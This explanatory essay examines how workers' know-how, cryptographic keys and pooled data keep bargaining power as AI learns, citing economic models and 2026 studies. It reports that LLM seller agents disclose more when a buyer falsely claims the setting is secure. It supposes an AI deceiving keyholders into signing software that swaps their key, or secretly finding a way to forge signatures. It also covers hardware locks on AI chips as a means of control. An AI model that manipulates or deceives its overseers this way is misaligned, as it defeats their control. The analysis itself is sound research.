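A secure room is useful only if the seller's delegate behaves differently inside it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), funded by ARIA, tested whether language models do. Ten models each played a seller's agent answering a buyer's questions about ten inventions. Bottazzi and Park told some agents that the setting was not secure and others that it was. Some of the second group also received the result of a simulated security check, pass or fail. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

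| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The setting is not secure | 0.30 |
| The setting is secure | 0.45 |
| The setting is secure, and the check passes | 0.47 |
| The setting is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed than when they had only the claim of security. A passed check had no consistent effect. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.24 with the claim alone to 0.64, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.57 to 0.16. The claim alone raised average disclosure by almost half, which suggests that a buyer who falsely claims the setting is secure could get some of the idea without paying.

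Bottazzi and Park also describe an earlier trial in which models played the board game Diplomacy, where players form alliances in private talks. Confidential negotiations led to fewer and weaker alliances, although the researchers had expected more.

None of the invention tests took place in a real sealed environment, and how much a model discloses is only a rough sign of whether it treats the setting as safe. The gullibility is easier to fix than the excessive caution. An ordinary program can verify the attestation and withhold the invention from the delegate until it passes, so no language model has to judge a certificate. But if the delegate still discloses too little inside the sealed environment, the company may reject a method it would have paid well for.

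### Would a much abler buyer pay a fair price?

The sealed environment protects the technician from theft but doesn't ensure a fair price, since it would carry out a deal at 21 just as it would a deal at 60. If the company's agent could secure 90% of the surplus of 80, the technician would get 20 + 8 = 28. The delegate can guarantee at least 20 by refusing anything less, but the other 40 in the fair price of 60 depends on assuming an even split.

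Stephenson and colleagues consider agents that make mistakes. A budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. In one of their calculations, where the seller's fair share is 60%, a buyer without a budget limit loses money on average once errors can exceed 40% of the value of the best possible idea. A budget limit raises that threshold to 60%. But these errors are random and average zero, whereas a far more capable opponent would cause errors that nearly all favoured the buyer.

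A buyer can also use its agent's budget to lower the price. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and the seller could always make a fifth of its value alone. If they split the gains from a sale evenly, the buyer averages 20 and the seller 30. Now suppose the buyer gives its agent only 20 to spend. The agent cannot get more money once it is inside the sealed environment, so it is committed to that limit in a way that the agent haggling over the camera was not. Even the owner of the best idea could make only 20 alone, so no seller gains by walking away. The buyer's average rises to 33.3 and the seller's falls to 16.7.

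Sellers can respond by insisting on seeing the budget before they enter, or by selling only part of the idea if the budget is small. The first response seems more useful for a boiler method, which may not work if the technician leaves out half of it.

A firm minimum price, enforced by ordinary code, would help more than a clever delegate, much as stubbornness protected the seller from the trained buyer in the earlier experiments. The minimum is hard to set because the technician knows what the method would earn locally, but the company has a much better idea of what it would save across thousands of buildings, and its agent has a strong incentive to understate that figure. Paying the technician a share of the measured gas savings, as in Anton and Yao's profit-based contracts, would avoid the guesswork, but someone would have to read the meters honestly and a court would have to enforce the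 payments.

These are arguments from theory. Neither Stephenson and colleagues nor Bottazzi and Park matched a strong buyer's agent against a weak seller's.

### When the customer reveals the secret

The discussion so far has treated the AI's side as the buyer of know-how, but people also give know-how away when they are the customers. In July 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called this *The Reverse Information Paradox*. In Arrow's version, a seller must reveal knowledge to sell it, while in Nadella's, a customer must reveal knowledge to get good results from an AI model, and so gives up both money and know-how.

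Suppose the technician asks an AI model why a boiler keeps cutting out. The model's output identifies the thermostat as the cause, and the technician replies that an earlier contractor fitted a valve backwards. The correction solves the problem, but it also gives the provider information that no manual contains. Nadella regards such corrections as especially valuable, along with prompts and records of how agents use tools. He also complains that AI companies reserve the right to learn from their customers while restricting how customers may use a model's outputs to train their own models.

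Nadella's remedy is a "trust boundary" that nothing crosses without the company's consent. Inside it, a company would keep its data, its records of AI use, its tests of what counts as good work and any models it had adapted. It would also make sure it could replace any outside model with another. Microsoft sells cloud services for building such systems, so Nadella has a commercial interest in the advice. He doesn't estimate how much know-how leaks. The amount presumably depends on the contract, since some providers promise business customers not to train on their data.

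Chip designers have a similar worry, because they work with confidential details of how factories make chips. *SABLE* (2026) describes a system that lets them use a cloud model even if the provider records, trains on or later searches everything it receives. The confidential files stay on the designers' machines, and the system removes protected details from the results before the cloud model sees them. The model still gets enough information to suggest improvements. This approach should work when the question can be asked without revealing the secret. It would not help the technician much, because the backwards valve is both the secret and the answer.

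Nadella's boundary also doesn't protect the technician's interests. It stops know-how from reaching the AI provider, but within the boundary the company accumulates its employees' corrections and trains models on them. Nadella wants a company to keep its "veteran" capability when it changes models, and the company would presumably also keep that capability when an experienced employee leaves.

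## How long does local knowledge keep its value once AI can learn it?

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought no central office could ever collect facts such as which valve an earlier contractor fitted backwards. In 1945 he was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek replied that good decisions depend on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as who has spare stock this week or which vehicle is about to travel half empty. People cannot send all of this knowledge to a planner, because it changes quickly and they often cannot put it into words. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

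Hayek was arguing about efficiency, but his premise that local knowledge cannot be transferred also matters for pay. As long as it holds, a technician can bargain with what they know. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) analyzes what happens when AI makes that premise false.

### Who should own the tools?

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, and the managers cannot work together without headquarters. They could run two cafés in a chain, or be technicians who look after different buildings for the same dispatcher. The three parties first agree on who will own the assets, such as the ovens or the vans. Each then decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes or a building's quirks. Finally, they divide what they produce by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what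 it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

In an invented example, learning about the boilers costs a technician 8 and adds 12 to what they produce with headquarters. If the technician owns the van and tools, the learning also adds 6 to what they could earn alone. The technician arrives before headquarters in half of the possible orders and after it in the other half, so the learning raises their pay by 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 9, which is worth the cost of 8. If headquarters owns the van and tools, the technician can earn nothing alone, so the learning raises their pay by only 0.5 × 12 = 6, and they choose not to learn.

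Headquarters gains nothing from owning tools it doesn't know how to use, so its incentives are the same whether or not it owns them. As long as nobody can transfer the knowledge, the three parties together do best if the technicians own the tools, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of property.

AI changes the result by codifying the knowledge. Headquarters can then own the know-how along with the tools, and may use everything better together than the technicians could separately. Let λ be the factor by which joint control multiplies the benefit of a technician's effort, and α the fraction of the benefit that the technician could get alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total if

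λ > 1 + 3α.

In the example, α is 6/12 = 0.5, so joint control would have to make the effort more than 2.5 times as productive. For a technician who alone could get only a tenth of the benefit, a factor above 1.3 would be enough.

Headquarters must also be able to process the data it collects. With 100 similar sites and an α of 0.5, a headquarters that can process data from only 20 of them needs a λ above about 7.6. If AI lets it process data from all 100, the threshold drops to about 1.5.

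These conditions concern the total rather than local people's share of it. A technician who gives up the tools also gives up the option of working alone, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect centralisation to reduce both people's bargaining power and their reasons to learn. Their model may still overstate how well the managers do, because in it, output always depends partly on the managers' effort. If AI could supply that effort too, the managers would have nothing left to contribute.

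### Know-how can also flow outwards

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Much of their evidence predates modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and other research has found that companies that invest heavily in information technology grow larger. This evidence fits the theory, but mergers and cheaper transport could have produced similar trends. The evidence also doesn't show what happened to the pay of the people who used to make the decisions.

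In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, Goldfarb points out that headquarters has its own know-how. A café chain's central office knows about marketing and supply chains, while much of what its local managers do is already in the franchise manual. With a capable AI, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. Goldfarb expects many people to get such tools if AI spreads as personal computers and the internet did and several developers keep competing.

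AI would help these independent owners by raising their disagreement payoff, which is what they earn without a deal, rather than by protecting what they know. In the original building-maintenance example, the technician's pay fell to 10 once the AI could earn 90 alone, because odd jobs paid only 10. If a rented AI let the technician earn 30 from odd jobs, the technician would get at least 30 however much the company had learned. But other people can rent the same AI, and competition among them could push those earnings back down.

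Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that know-how can spread outwards from the centre, but they still expect centralisation to prevail wherever joint control matters a great deal. They list some exceptions. People may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, in work that depends on touch or on reading faces, and in serving customers with unusual tastes. Licensing laws may require a human doctor or pilot, and many people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to shrink as AI improves. Some decisions may also stay local without a human making them, as when a rover on Mars has to decide for itself because it cannot wait for instructions from Earth.

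### Stocks and flows

The AI needs to learn some of the technician's knowledge only once. The backwards valve, for example, will stay backwards until someone refits it. Other knowledge goes out of date because tenants move, parts wear out and last winter's repair stops working. An AI that learned everything in January and nothing after that would know less than the technician by December.

Suppose the technician's know-how is worth 100 a year to the AI, and they split this evenly. By watching the work, the AI learns 30% of what it doesn't yet know each year. If nothing in the buildings changes, the technician earns 50 in the first year, 35 in the second, 24.5 in the third, and only about 2 in the tenth. The ten-year total is 162, compared with 500 if the AI had learned nothing.

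Now suppose that 20% of what the AI has learned also goes stale each year, while the technician keeps up with the changes. The technician's income falls more slowly and settles near 23 a year. In general, if the AI closes a fraction l of the gap each year and a fraction s of its knowledge then goes stale, the income settles at

50 × s/(s + l − sl).

| Gap the AI closes each year | AI's knowledge that goes stale each year | Technician's income over ten years | Income settles at |
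|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 162 | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | 289 | 23 |
| 30% | 50% | 402 | 38 |
| 90% | 0% | 56 | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 151 | 11 |
| 90% | 50% | 288 | 26 |

A technician in fast-changing buildings can earn as much from an AI that learns quickly as a technician in more stable buildings earns from one that learns slowly. Technicians can earn from new knowledge only while they hear about changes before the AI does, so their earnings also depend on how often it catches up. If the AI learned everything the technician knew once a year, a fifth of that knowledge would go stale before the next update, and the technician would still earn 10 a year. If it caught up completely every month, the technician would earn about 0.9.

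Keeping up also takes work. If the technician values the time it takes at 25 a year, they will do it for an income of 50 but not for 23. Once they stop, the AI's knowledge goes stale and both sides lose. The AI's owner could promise higher pay in advance, but no contract can specify how much someone should learn, which is the problem Brynjolfsson and Hitzig started from.

New technicians also have to learn from experienced ones. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who accept low pay for routine work because it lets them watch experts. When machines take over the routine work, the experts immediately become more productive, but fewer novices learn the job. Ide calculates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would reduce long-run US growth per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and that automating 30% would reduce it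 by about 0.35 points. The calculation is deliberately rough and leaves out any new ideas that AI might contribute. If Ide is right, today's experts may gain some bargaining power because fewer people will be able to replace them, but many novices will never acquire the knowledge that would give them the same power.

### Buying know-how and recording it

The 30% in the example is a guess, and evidence on how quickly AI captures local knowledge is patchy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond on an AI tool that suggested replies to customer-support staff. The tool was trained on earlier conversations and spread the best workers' methods to the rest. Newer and less skilled workers improved the most. The best workers gained little, and their colleagues could now do more of what had set them apart.

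AI companies also buy expertise directly. Recruiters have offered lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train models, condensed-matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The lawyer is paid once for each hour, but the developer can use the lesson for as long as it stays correct. In the example with a fixed stock of knowledge, being watched costs the technician 338 over ten years, so they should want at least that much to agree to it. They can hold out for that amount only if the AI cannot learn the same things from someone else. Thousands of lawyers know the same law, so their hourly rate probably reflects what they could earn elsewhere more than what their knowledge is worth to the developer.

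Pay for apparently similar AI training work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the rates that platforms advertise. On December 4, 2026, the median for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The category is broad, so the jobs may require quite different qualifications, but some applicants may also have little idea what their knowledge is worth to the buyer.

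The buying has probably been uneven across occupations. *A benchmark map of the US economy*, by Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI labs, maps 29 sets of AI tests onto American jobs. The tests cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%. They reach 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. The map is only a rough guide to whose know-how AI companies have already captured, because a task without a public test may still appear in private training data.

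Employers can record workers' know-how without buying it separately. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots to train AI. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a memo told employees they could help just by doing their daily work. Meta was preparing to cut up to a fifth of its workforce at the time. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* compared the plan to Taylorism, a movement a century ago in which managers timed factory workers with stopwatches.

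Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the recordings, so the case shows how easily an employer can start collecting such data but not how much an AI learns from it.

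Factory workers in India have had less say. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory for $90 a month. She had worn a head-mounted camera three times before an NPR reporter told her the footage was for training robots. Some other workers receive hourly pay for such recordings. The head of the company that collects the footage expects robots to cost more than human workers in India, so her job may be safe for some time. However, that safety would come from her low wage rather than her know-how, and the price of a robot would limit any raise she could ask for.

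An employer may want to replace knowledgeable staff even when this is wasteful. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) explain in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that workers with specialised knowledge often earn more than they could elsewhere, which gives managers a reason to make them replaceable. In the original building-maintenance example, the AI's owner kept 75 of the 100 that the AI and the technician produced together. The owner would prefer a standardised system that earned 80 without a technician, even though total earnings, including the technician's 10 from odd jobs, would fall from 100 to 90. Acemoglu and colleagues call the unpaid harvesting of people's skills "expertise theft" and doubt that many employees would willingly train their replacements. Workers may well respond by keeping what they know to themselves.

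### When the AI can find out for itself

Keeping quiet protects the value of knowledge only if the AI has to learn it from people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe "machine-native knowledge", patterns that no person could feasibly list, such as those AI has found in protein structures, payment fraud and rapid trading. An AI with a sensor on every pipe and permission to try different settings could discover the backwards valve from pressure readings. It might also notice a worn part before the technician's next visit, in which case the technician's flow of new knowledge would lose its value too.

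Heating experiments in real buildings are slow because winter comes only once a year, and a failed test can leave tenants without heating. An AI that manages thousands of buildings can collect data from all of them in a single winter, but it would learn mainly what the buildings have in common. It might still pay a building's technician for a quick answer about that building's boiler. The payment could not exceed what the AI would spend to find out by itself, and that amount will fall as sensors and robots improve.

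The technician would then lose bargaining power without revealing anything, because nobody would need what they knew. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about humanity as a whole. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those institutions cannot run without human work and thought. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. A state that depends on taxes from workers has reason to care how they fare, but a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to.

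This can happen without any AI plotting against people, because companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose customers to companies that do not. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, much like the technician who stops keeping up once the income drops to 23. That would speed up the process.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich by owning capital or receiving state payments, even if labour's share of income fell towards zero. Those incomes would depend on property rights and political decisions, not on what the recipients knew. They do not say how fast this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the gap between the technician and the AI might stop closing, and the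 technician would keep whatever income was left.

### What the AI would still have to ask for

The AI needs some things from the people in the buildings that better sensors cannot supply, such as consent. If the law requires a tenant's permission for a repair visit, the tenant still has to give it, even if the AI correctly predicts that they would agree. The tenant can therefore refuse or set conditions.

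Personal wishes are a less secure source of bargaining power. An AI can often run a tenant's heating on a good guess, even though only the tenant can finally say how warm they want the flat, and they may change their mind. If the tenant tells it more, they usually get a warmer flat rather than a payment. As the camera sale showed, revealing how much one wants something can also raise its price.

Physical access may keep its value longer than local knowledge. Until robots can repair a boiler cheaply, a person has to do it, but other technicians can do the same work, so it may pay little. The person who controls entry to the boiler room may have more bargaining power, because even an AI with complete knowledge of the boiler cannot reach it without them unless it finds another way in.

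## Do keys protect the weaker side better than knowledge?

A person who controls entry to the boiler room doesn't need to know anything about boilers. A digital key gives its holder the same kind of control, and it avoids the main weakness of know-how. Repairing a boiler in front of a camera teaches the AI something, but the technician can use a well-designed key every day for years without revealing it.

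A password is not well designed in this sense, because whoever types it gives it to the machine that checks it, and an AI that runs the machine can copy it the first time. A digital signature solves this problem with two linked numbers, a private key that the technician keeps and a public key that the technician publishes. The technician uses the private key to turn a command, such as setting a boiler to 70 degrees on Friday, into a signature. The control system then uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that exact command.

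RSA, published in 1978, is one way to do this. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the technician raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves 4 again. A forger needs the 7, and can calculate it only by working out that 33 is 3 × 11. Factoring 33 is easy, but real keys commonly use numbers with more than 600 digits.

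### Splitting a key

Suppose the control system is worth 100 to the AI if somebody signs its commands and nothing otherwise, and the key has no other use. The Shapley value gives a single keyholder 50, the same as it gives a technician nobody can replace.

If two people hold keys and both must sign, whoever arrives last of the three parties adds the whole 100. Each party gets 33.3, so the keyholders get 66.7 between them. If any one of three holders can sign, the AI adds 100 unless it arrives first, so it gets 75 and the holders share 25. If any two of the three must sign, the AI adds 100 only when it arrives third or fourth, and the holders share 50. In general, when any k of n holders must sign, together they get

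100 × k/(n + 1).

A method Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split one key among several people. To let any two of three people recover a secret number, the key's owner draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, and gives each person one point on the line. Two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. A newer method, threshold signatures, lets the holders sign together without ever assembling the whole key on one machine.

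The best arrangement depends on what could go wrong. The table assumes that each key has a 10% chance of being stolen and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable because its holder has lost it, fallen ill or refused to sign.

| Who must sign | Holders' total | Each holder | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few can sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 50 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
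| Both of two | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1% | 19% |
| Any one of three | 25 | 8.3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 50 | 16.7 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 75 | 25 | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring everyone to sign brings the holders the most money and protects best against theft, but it makes deadlock most likely. The real risk of deadlock is probably higher than the table shows, because each holder can demand extra for being the last to agree. When any two of three can sign, the holders may undercut one another, as interchangeable technicians would, and end up with far less than 50.

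The table also treats thefts as independent. An AI that finds a flaw in a popular device could steal every key stored on it, so the holders would be safer using different devices. If the AI steals even one of three keys when any two are enough, it needs only one of the other two holders, and their total falls to 33.3.

### Getting past the keyholder

Greater capability makes remote theft easier. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A key that never leaves a separate chip is harder to steal remotely. However, Garrett guesses in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that extracting a key from the security chip in an ordinary computer costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. That would be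 a good investment for a thief who could get hold of the device and wanted a control system worth $100,000 a year. As with trusted execution environments, the protection depends greatly on who has physical access to the hardware.

An AI may not need to steal the key if it can deceive the holder. A signature proves that someone used the key, not that they understood what they signed. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve each transfer. The approvers' screens showed a routine payment, but the data they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. A separate device that displays the true command would help, but only if the holder can judge what the command does. The technician can assess "70 degrees on Friday" but not 50,000 lines of new control software, which might include an instruction to accept a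 different key. Greater capability probably helps an AI more with deception than with anything else on this list. Splitting the key among several holders offers little protection if they all rely on the same explanation.

The AI can also avoid needing the key by replacing the system it unlocks. If a new control system costs 30, the AI can get 70 without the technician, so the surplus is 30 and an even split gives the technician 15. If better engineering reduces the cost to 10, the technician gets 5. Greater capability therefore reduces the value of a key to any replaceable system. Capability matters less when the key unlocks a unique set of encrypted records, because an AI that cannot read the records has nothing to rebuild them from.

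### Breaking the mathematics

The remaining technical attack is to calculate the private key from the public one. For RSA, this means factoring a number like 33 but far larger. The public record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020, but AI coding agents helped break it twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit one (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, PostQuantum.com). Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, and the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). That is equivalent to some 1,100 processors running throughout.

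Neither result threatens the 2048-bit keys in common use. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, which means that breaking it takes roughly 2⁷⁴ steps. A 2048-bit key is usually rated at 112 bits, so breaking one would take about 2³⁸, or 275 billion, times as much work. Old 1024-bit keys are more vulnerable. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack them, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

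AI has also found new weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, a British cybersecurity official whom the US government had briefed confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

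Outsiders have used an advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December to try to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used alternative to RSA with shorter keys, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA had already been recommending larger curves. Garrett finds a further clue in Google's Chrome browser, which is withdrawing trust from P-256, one of these curves, in certificates that vouch for other certificates, but still accepts 2048-bit RSA for the same purpose.

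The NSA also still accepts RSA keys of at least 3072 bits. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the security researcher Steven Bellovin says this suggests that AI has made no breakthrough in factoring. But according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

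A keyholder's safest course is to move to post-quantum signatures, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. The two companies say their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. But post-quantum schemes are not guaranteed to be secure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack recovers keys from a weaker version of HAWK within hours, according to cryptographer Matthew Green's post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026).

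In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind the NIST standards. A group of outside cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that using the attack against the standards themselves would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. They expect the attack to improve, and advise organisations to build systems that let them quickly replace one cryptographic scheme with another.

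Greater capability makes it easier to find any flaw that exists, but it does not make guessing keys practical. An attacker trying a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to go through every 128-bit key. However, as Hurst points out, it remains an open question how hard the underlying mathematical problems are, so a keyholder cannot be certain that no shortcut exists. The AI may also find a shortcut first and keep it secret, in which case the keyholder would be asking 50 for a signature that the AI could forge.

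If the technician switches to a sound signature scheme before anyone can break the old one, the old signing key becomes useless to a forger. Encrypted records are more exposed, because an opponent can copy them today and decrypt them years later.

### Keys for AI chips

States could hold keys to the chips that run AI. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building security features into AI chips so that governments could enforce rules on their use, for example through licences that need regular renewal. James Petrie's "offline licensing", from the same year, would allow a chip a set amount of computation, after which its owner would need a new signed licence. Hardware-enabled guarantees are more flexible. A secure processor beside the AI chip checks that work follows agreed rules and blocks any that doesn't.

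These proposals are meant to enforce export controls and safety rules, not to pay keyholders. But anyone whose signature a data centre needs can ask for something in return. Suppose the chips are worth 100 a year to the company running them, and five states hold keys. If all five must sign, the formula gives the states 83.3 in total, but if each has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chips stop 41% of the time. If any three signatures are enough, the states get 50 in total and the chance of a stoppage is below 1%. When the rule is a simple majority of an odd number of holders, the holders get 50 in total however many there are, so 1,001 citizens holding keys would get about 0.05 each.

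Chips without locks reduce these sums. If older or foreign chips let the company earn 40 without a licence, a single keyholder gets (100 − 40)/2 = 30. A very capable AI could help design new unlocked chips, although building the factories would still take years. The company also has the locked chips in its own building and can try to tamper with them.

Changes in cryptography could be especially hard to handle in hardware. Garrett notes that most computer security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA and P-256. If an AI chip could check only one kind of signature and someone learned to forge it, the state might have to replace the chip to restore the lock.

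### Would the holder really refuse?

A key gives its holder little bargaining power if refusing to sign would hurt the holder more than the AI. Suppose the licensed chips earn the company 100 a year and also provide the state's citizens with free services worth 60, such as medical advice and traffic control. If the state refuses to sign, both benefits disappear. The surplus is 160, and an even split gives each side 80. The citizens already receive 60 through the services, so the company pays the state only 20. For services worth b, the payment is

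(100 − b)/2.

The payment falls to zero when the services are worth 100. Above that, the state would be better off paying the company than having the chips switched off. This can happen without any threat from the AI, if it becomes more useful to the citizens than to its owner. If both benefits grow tenfold, to 1,000 for the company and 600 for the citizens, the payment also grows tenfold, to 200. Greater capability therefore weakens the threat only when the holder's dependence on the AI grows faster than the company's earnings.

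Even this calculation assumes that the company believes the threat. A government that would have to close hospitals may give in within days, so a patient opponent could wait. Smaller threats are easier to believe. In a one-day refusal to sign, the citizens would lose about 0.16 and the company about 0.27. Short licences also help because they expire unless the state acts, so officials don't have to order a shutdown. Keeping hospitals running on other computers would help even more, since it lowers b.

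### A secret or a right?

A key fits the definition of private information, but the regulator's bargaining power comes from its legal right to refuse permission. Secrecy keeps others from forging that permission. The regulator could destroy its licence key, register a new random one and have the same bargaining power as before, whereas the technician could not replace what they know about the boilers with other facts. If lawmakers repealed the licensing requirement, manufacturers could sell chips without locks, and the regulator's key would lose its value even if it remained secret.

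The technician's key depends on the law in the same way. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give managers the passwords to the city's network. He gave them to the mayor while in jail, and in 2010 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. The passwords were secret and the city needed them, but Childs had no right to withhold them.

Bitcoin keys come closest to working without a legal right. The network moves coins for anyone with a valid signature, whoever legally owns them, and no authority can issue the owner a new key. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that, hours after the NSA's warning, four wallets inactive since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address. But even these keys work only because thousands of other people run software that recognises them.

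Keys therefore protect the weaker side better than know-how against an AI that learns by watching, but only while the lock stays in place and the holder has the right to refuse. If the buildings' owner dismisses the technician, the control system can stop accepting the technician's key the same afternoon, though the technician will still remember which valve is backwards.

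## Do people gain by bargaining together over their data?

When any one of three keyholders could sign, the AI could play them off against one another. People who supply data are usually in the same position as those keyholders. An AI learning to fix boilers needs enough repair records but can do without any particular technician's, even though no two technicians' records are identical.

Suppose either of two technicians' records would be worth 100 to the AI, having both sets would be worth no more than having one, and each bargain splits the gain equally. If the technicians bargain separately and each takes the other's sale as given, neither set adds anything, so the AI keeps the whole 100. If they bargain together, a refusal would leave the AI with no records, so they get 50, or 25 each. The Shapley value gives each technician 16.7 rather than nothing, because it also counts the cases in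 which the other has not yet sold.

Most data overlaps only partly. If one set were worth 80 and both were worth 100, each technician would get 10 by bargaining separately and 25 by bargaining together. But bargaining together raises their income only when one person's data can replace another's. If the AI needed both sets, each technician would add the full 100 and could ask for 50, so bargaining together would halve their income.

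### What workers do when they find out

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) studied this competition among employees whose work trains their employer's AI. They first surveyed 1,039 full-time US workers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. In areas such as client work and project management, more than 80% said they had know-how that their employer had never recorded.

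Each worker watched one of two short videos, chosen at random. Both described AI handling customer calls, filing expenses and making slides, but only one explained that such systems can learn from recordings of employees at work. Workers who saw that explanation scored 35% higher on an index of how unwilling they were to share their knowledge with their employer through documentation, recorded demonstrations, extra monitoring, private messages or saved AI prompts. They were also somewhat more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, though that difference could be due to chance.

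Workers risked nothing by giving such answers, so Cullen and colleagues also asked about answering surveys, which all the participants really did for money. Workers who had seen the explanation were about 3% less willing to let an AI survey-taker learn from their responses. They asked for $13 more, or about 25%, to complete a longer survey designed to train such an AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap was only $4 among workers who were reminded that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high.

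The March 2026 version reports a stronger result, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. The study offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

Cullen and colleagues then described three policies to the workers who had seen the explanation. Support for individual ownership, meaning a right to sell or withhold one's own work data, was about 70% according to the text of the 2025 draft but 64% according to its chart. About 46% supported collective ownership, and the same share supported a ban on using work data to develop AI.

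### Who should own the recordings?

The policy that workers liked best does badly in Cullen and colleagues' model, which has one firm, several workers and two periods. In the first period, workers decide how much of their know-how to use on the job, where the firm can record it. In the second, an AI trained on the recordings can fill any vacant position, which raises the firm's disagreement payoff. The firm bargains with each worker separately. It cannot specify in a contract what a worker should reveal, or commit itself to next period's wages. If a worker produces θ, the AI would produce α in the same job, and the worker gets a fraction γ of the surplus, the second-period wage is

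γ(θ − α),

or zero once the AI is as good as the worker.

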